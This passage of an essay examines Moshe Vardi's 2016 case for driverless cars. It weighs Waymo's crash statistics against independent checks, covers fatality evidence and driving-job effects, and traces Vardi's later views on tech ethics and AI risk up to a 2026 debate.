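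The result therefore depends mostly on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, leaving out freeways. They then give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. They count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, since an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Counting a collision between two human drivers only once would make human driving look safer than it is.

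People do not report every crash to the police, but federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. The researchers correct for this by assuming that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. They do not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate the difference.

Other gaps in the data could favor either side. The mileage records do not show the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, so it compares Waymo with existing traffic. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat.

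### Checks on Waymo's figures

Waymo selects and analyzes these data itself, but it publishes the underlying files, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. In a post by Waymo (2026), Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said that the company's cars now drive enough miles to be compared directly with human drivers, and that the company takes the mismatch between the two kinds of data seriously in its methods.

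IIHS made a more independent check in July 2026. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining crashes to the police. These included 64 crashes of Waymo cars in driverless operation. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

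The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the rate for human drivers. For crashes with injuries, however, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as the 82% Waymo reported.

This is well above IIHS's 2020 estimate of a third, perhaps partly because Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. The comparison is not exact, because IIHS assumed roads without human drivers, but sharing the road with them should make it harder to keep crash rates low.

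Insurance claims provide another test, because they do not depend on anyone's judgment about which crashes to count. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, covered 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that the study found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% below the human rate. Human drivers would have produced roughly 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so old cars in the human benchmark explain little of Waymo's advantage.

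*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a different method that needs no mileage figures, so it could include companies that publish none. It used a language model to sort the crash reports of all American operators by type, then compared the mix with a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind.

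The result for turns is relevant to Levy and Murnane's example of the left turn across oncoming traffic. A smaller share of crashes does not by itself prove a lower crash rate, but Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from its benchmark.

Jang also found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often somebody was injured. The car had no passenger in 52% of the driverless crashes, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This effect could become more important, since 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no rider, according to Hubbard. But empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's record, because its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with an injury.

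### Why deaths are harder to judge

Vardi's argument was about deaths, and there is still little evidence on whether driverless cars reduce them. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads where Waymo does not drive. With so few expected deaths, even a record of none could be partly luck. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

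In 2016 Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated for RAND that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. At the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo passed 275 million miles in the summer of 2026.

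But the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the end of 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider. Neither case suggests that the software drove badly, but both count because the human death rate also includes people who were hit while doing nothing wrong. With two deaths, the required distance by the same calculation is about 580 million miles.

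Waymo has tried to get around the shortage of data with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that fewer serious injuries will mean fewer deaths, but a company's simulation of its own software is weaker evidence than miles driven on real roads.

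### The case against the safety record

Some critics accept the figures but object to using human drivers as the standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in the headline of its report on the IIHS study. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that people expect robots to do better than humans and that the cars have to be "magnitudes safer". Waymo comes close to that on serious-injury crashes, with about one for every 19 expected. The reduction is smaller for all police-reportable crashes, where the IIHS figure is about one for every three expected.

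A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows why an average may not satisfy people. A Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. Fast braking may have spared the child a worse injury, but a careful person might already have been driving more slowly.

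Crash statistics also leave out dangerous driving that causes no crash. Paoletto reported that the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in Waymo's comparison. California's regulators nevertheless called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways. That judgment does not conflict with Waymo's comparison, because Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets.

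The good results also come from only one company, Waymo. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their driverless mileage, and it warned that the federal reporting system could not keep up with a large expansion. Crash reports were sorted by hand, which was workable for 736 crashes but would not be for many thousands. Regulators therefore have no reliable way to tell whether another company's cars are as safe.

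### How many lives so far

Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, and the company estimated that this prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. By late November they were driving about 6 million miles a week, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or more than 60 billion a week, so Waymo's share was about one mile in 10,000.

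At the average American death rate, human drivers covering 6 million miles a week would be involved in three or four deaths a year. Waymo's cars would save that many lives if they prevented every one of those deaths, compared with the million in Vardi's column. The World Health Organization's most recent global report, published in 2023, estimated that there were 1.19 million road deaths in 2021. Vardi's estimate of the per-mile benefit of automated driving has held up far better than his critics expected, but the cars would have to replace human drivers almost everywhere to reach his total.

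### Driving jobs

The job losses Vardi predicted have not yet happened on a large scale either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, more than half the number of driving jobs of all kinds that the Commerce Department counted in 2015. Ride-hailing drivers are harder to count because most are independent contractors and many work only a few hours a week.

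Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told The New York Times that after a few years in several markets "we haven't eliminated jobs in those markets". Burleigh (2026) reports in *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* that she pointed to technicians, fleet operators and the workers who build charging stations.

The statement is hard to test, and it could be true even if drivers are worse off. Ride-hailing companies do not lay off contract drivers when demand falls. The drivers wait longer between passengers, earn less, and may eventually stop driving, without any employer recording a lost job. The possible national effect is still small. If a full-time driver completes 80 rides a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides equal the work of about 6,000 drivers, and some of those rides would not have taken place without Waymo. But the rides are concentrated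 in a few cities, where drivers could feel the competition long before it shows in national figures.

The jobs created by driverless cars would replace only a small share of driving jobs. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, projected in 2024 that putting 9 million automated vehicles on the road over 15 years would create more than 114,000 jobs in making, distributing and maintaining them. The estimate assumes 600,000 new vehicles a year and 190 workers for every 1,000 of them. Even if former drivers filled all of these jobs, that would employ only about 3% of the 3.8 million people who had driving jobs in 2015.

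Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has been more candid than Waymo about possible job losses. In September 2025 he said that Uber would have more human drivers and couriers for the next five to seven years because the business was growing so fast. Slashdot's *Uber CEO Says Robotaxis Could Displace Drivers in 10 To 15 Years* (2025) reports that he expected the loss of drivers' jobs to be "a real issue" in 10 to 15 years, which would be between 2035 and 2040. Uber benefits from reassuring the drivers it still needs, but its forecast is consistent with the present size of the robotaxi fleet, which FutureSearch puts at about 4,500 cars for Waymo.

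Trucking has more jobs at stake and is moving even more slowly. Roush, the company that fits Aurora's system to new trucks, aimed to be fitting 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). A driverless truck does not have to stop for rest, so it might do the work of two or three drivers. Adding 1,000 trucks a year would therefore displace at most 3,000 drivers a year, a little over 0.1% of the total. Production would have to grow many times over to cause losses on the scale Vardi predicted.

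In August 2026 the Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, sued to have California's new rules on driverless trucks repealed. Days later the state gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test such trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

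## Vardi's later views on automation, 2017 to 2026

Vardi soon began to act on his column's second duty, to work with social scientists. On June 23, 2016, he spoke at a conference in New York on the future of work. Communications of the ACM reported that he predicted driverless cars would end all 1.25 million road deaths a year, a stronger claim than the column's, and eliminate about 10 million American jobs. By his own count, only about 4 million Americans were professional drivers. He thought the people affected, who typically had at most a high school education, were more likely to move to worse-paid work than to better jobs.

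That November, Vardi connected job losses with politics in *Globalization, Computing, and Their Political Impact*. He returned to a 2006 offshoring study he had helped lead, which found that computing jobs were not leaving rich countries. He still thought this was correct, but regretted that the study had looked only at computing. American manufacturers had met foreign competition by replacing workers with machines. He argued that economic grievances largely explained the Brexit vote and the rise of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and cited the stagnant incomes of working- and middle-class people in rich countries as evidence. These figures fit his claim, but they do not show how the people with stagnant incomes voted. If he was right, losing millions of driving jobs could harm a country's politics as well as the drivers.

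### The Washington summit

Vardi's largest effort to bring technologists and social scientists together was a one-day summit in Washington. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended a $69,000 grant for it. According to the proposal, the summit would replace alarmist media accounts with an "informed and deliberate" discussion. Some of the alarmist headlines had come from Vardi's own forecasts a few months earlier.

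*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Davey, 2017) described six themes for the summit: education and training, the effect on communities, job polarization, insecure contract work, whether growth reaches the middle class, and the power of the largest companies. On the last theme, Vardi pointed out that Detroit's three largest companies employed 1.2 million people in 1990, while Silicon Valley's three largest employed only 190,000 in 2016 and were worth more than 20 times as much.

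Automation's effect on communities matters most for driving, because driving jobs cluster in particular places. Drivers held up to 9% of jobs in districts of the Bronx and Queens, up to 7% in parts of Southern California and South Texas, and over 4% in Wyoming and Idaho. Davey introduced these figures with the 15 million American jobs that involve operating a vehicle. Those are about a tenth of all jobs, a higher share than in any of the places listed, so the local figures probably count only people whose main task is driving. Nationally, such people hold a little under 3% of jobs, so a loss that looks small for the country could be about three times as large, as a share of jobs, in parts of New York. Vardi's precedent was the Rust Belt, where the loss of manufacturing jobs had damaged whole towns as well as the workers.

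The summit took place on December 12, 2017. The agenda in the Computing Research Association's *Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017) scheduled technology and its effects for the morning and policy for the afternoon. Mark Campbell of Cornell University spoke about autonomous vehicles, David Blustein of Boston College about work and well-being, and Michael Hicks of Ball State University about communities vulnerable to automation and trade. This was the kind of meeting Vardi's column had called for, although the agenda lists no speaker from a trade union. The column had also asked computing professionals to help find remedies, but the summit's goal was more modest. Vardi said in Rice University's *Rice to co-host technology and jobs summit in D.C. Dec. 12* (2017) that he wanted to "put the issue of technology and jobs on the national agenda".

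In a January 2017 editor's letter in Communications of the ACM, Vardi had explained why he thought technologists needed this help. He was responding to Kentaro Toyama, who argued that computing cannot solve deep social problems by itself. Vardi largely agreed. The American poverty rate had stayed between 13% and 15% through 50 years of advances in computing, and a project to give laptops to poor schoolchildren had failed because its founders did not understand the conditions in which the children would use them. But he thought Toyama went too far, because a vaccine had nearly wiped out polio. "Some social problems do have technical solutions!" he wrote. He did not mention driverless cars, but in 2016 he had treated road deaths as a social problem with a technical solution.

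### From public policy to personal responsibility

Over the next few years Vardi wrote less about jobs and more about the conduct of technology companies and the people who work for them. At first he thought governments should deal with the companies. In *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, published in January 2019, he argued that computing was not having an ethical crisis, and drew a comparison with road deaths. The fatality rate had fallen for a century because of safer cars and roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws, rather than ethics training for drivers. He argued that people who object to internet companies collecting personal data should likewise demand laws against it, because a company will not give up a legal and very profitable business.

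His 2016 column did not mention these ordinary safety measures. In the 2019 column he also defended regulation against the complaint that it stifles innovation, writing that its whole point is to "chill certain kinds of innovation".

He then began to ask more of his own profession. In "ACM for the Public Good" (2023), he called on the association to dedicate itself to the public good, the standard its code of ethics sets for every member. "Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!" (January 2024) was much harsher. In it, he blamed social media for spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar and for harming the mental health of American teenagers, and traced both to the industry's pursuit of efficiency regardless of the consequences. He called on all computing professionals to accept responsibility.

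Vardi noted that the suicide rate among children aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017, and that the iPhone appeared in 2007. The timing alone does not show that phones caused the increase. The internal Facebook documents he quoted are more persuasive, because they record the company's own conclusion that it made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, published in December 2024, Vardi withdrew his 2019 answer. He still favored regulation, but now held that computing did have an ethics crisis, because most employees of the big technology companies did not ask whether their work served the public. He answered "It depends" to the question of whether it is ethical to work for such a company. His main example was Uber under its founder Travis Kalanick, when the company evaded regulations and, according to a magazine report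 he quoted, "shrugged off safety issues". He did not mention the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, after Kalanick had stepped down as chief executive.

### "Deploy" and "slow down"

In the interview with Vardi and Steffen, published in 2025, Vardi summed up his vision for AI as "slow down". He described ChatGPT as about a year old, so he probably gave the interview in late 2023. He wanted people to discuss the benefits, risks and consequences of a technology before its makers release it. He gave smartphones as an example of the opposite, saying that Apple introduced the iPhone, parents gave smartphones to their children, and people noticed the harm only later. He also wanted laws that anticipate risks, and an AI regulator staffed by lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts.

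Vardi told Communications of the ACM in March 2023 that computing should learn from the Amish, whose elders consider what a technology will do to their community before accepting it. They allow cellphones, because it is good for people to talk to each other, but reject cars, which would take people too far from home.

This advice conflicts with the duty to "develop and deploy" driverless cars mainly over timing. The 2016 column was itself a discussion of benefits and risks before the cars were in general use, and asking for such a discussion does not decide its outcome. But in 2016 Vardi called for deployment although nobody had a remedy for the job losses, while in the interview he wanted society to think through the consequences first. Waiting would lead to more deaths, according to RAND's model.

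One possible explanation is that driverless cars offer a large, countable benefit, which many AI products lack. Vardi still believed in that benefit. His 2023 paper *How To Be An Ethical Technologist* gives one example of what computing does for society: "the life-saving potential of driverless cars is enormous!" Vardi also expects in the paper that automating driving will do further harm to working-class people, so he repeats both halves of the 2016 argument. But he reused the sentence about saving lives, which also appears in the abstract of a talk by Horvitz and Vardi, *An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* It shows that he had not changed his mind about the cars, but not that he had examined the question again.

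In the interview he also praised how quickly the COVID vaccines arrived. He had expected them to take five years, but they came within a year, and he said that five years of the pandemic would have been disastrous.

The other possible explanation, which his writings support more directly, is that he had lost trust in the industry. He wanted to slow down because, as he told Steffen, many technology companies claim to be responsible but do not act accordingly, and society pursues profit "in a reckless way". By contrast, he never argued that driverless cars are an exception because their benefit can be counted, though his praise for vaccines suggests that he would accept that argument.

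His loss of trust raises a problem for the 2016 column that he has not addressed, because a duty to deploy driverless cars leaves much of the work to companies like Waymo and its sister company Google. He had cited Google as one of the companies that lost the public's trust, because it dismissed employees who raised ethical concerns. His 2019 column suggests an answer, which is to allow the cars on the road only under public safety rules, as the German ethics commission proposed.

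In the interview, Vardi was also more cautious about machine learning than in the column's account of AlphaGo. He used human driving to explain his current research. A driver recognizes a stop sign through fast, automatic thinking, and then stops because of a rule, which takes slower reasoning. He said that machine learning had made most of its recent progress on the fast kind of thinking, and that the challenge was to combine the two. He did not say whether the need for reasoning had changed his forecast for driverless cars.

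### The 2026 debate on AI risk

In March 2026 Vardi debated the dangers of AI with Liron Shapira, host of the online show *Doom Debates*, who published the exchange as *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*. Vardi expected the next wave of automation to hit low-skill office work. He said automation had already hit factory workers and their resentment had reshaped American politics, so he worried about what would happen when office workers lost their jobs too. He did not mention driverless cars in the debate, though about ten years earlier, when ASME asked him which technologies would soon take jobs, he had called them "the obvious thing."

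His long-term forecast had changed much less. He offered to bet that AI would not match human intelligence by 2030, but he would not bet against it happening by 2050. That timeline is close to his 2016 prediction that machines could do almost any job within 30 years.

Vardi put the chance that humanity will be "screwed" at 50%, and the chance that it will be extinct by 2050 at less than 1%. Shapira put the risk of extinction by 2050 at 50%. By "screwed" Vardi meant mainly mass unemployment and the political conflict that would follow, but he also feared that people would stop thinking hard and lose their sense of purpose. He gave no date for this and no test of whether it had happened, so nobody could later check his estimate. He also said that such numbers come "out of thin air", so he was using the 50% to express how worried he is.

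Vardi blamed part of the danger on his own field's choice of goal. He complained that AI researchers had concentrated on technology that replaces people rather than technology that augments them, as glasses do. He did not apply this distinction to cars. Automatic emergency braking helps a driver who stays in control, while a driverless car replaces the driver. By this standard, the technology he promoted in 2016 is the wrong kind for a truck driver but closer to a pair of glasses for a blind passenger, because the distinction depends on whose abilities one considers.

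Vardi doubted that an AI system would ever decide to kill everyone. During the debate he said he was revising his beliefs, and he settled instead on the danger that people would cause a catastrophe by using AI, for example by letting it control nuclear weapons. He expected precautions to keep this risk low, as treaties and the rule requiring two people to launch a missile had so far. He was more afraid of large technology companies, which he compared to superintelligent machines built to maximize profit.

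Vardi signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He told Shapira that signing did not mean he agreed with every line. He signed because companies were developing AI for profit, without regulation or liability, and he wanted society to have some control over it.

Vardi used a car journey to explain how he thinks about small risks. He said that if somebody offered him $10,000 to give a talk in Austin, about 200 miles from his home in Houston, he would ignore the risk of dying on the way, which he put at about one in a million, and go. If the risk were 1%, he would stay at home. His estimate is roughly right, since at the average American road death rate, a 200-mile drive has a 2.4 in a million chance of killing somebody.

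But his 2016 column depends on counting such risks. Each trip is safe enough for the person making it, but all the trips together kill more than a million people a year. By the same method, a one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion people die means 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than a year of road deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance means 8 million, or nearly seven years of road deaths. Both chances fall within Vardi's estimate of "less than one percent" for extinction.
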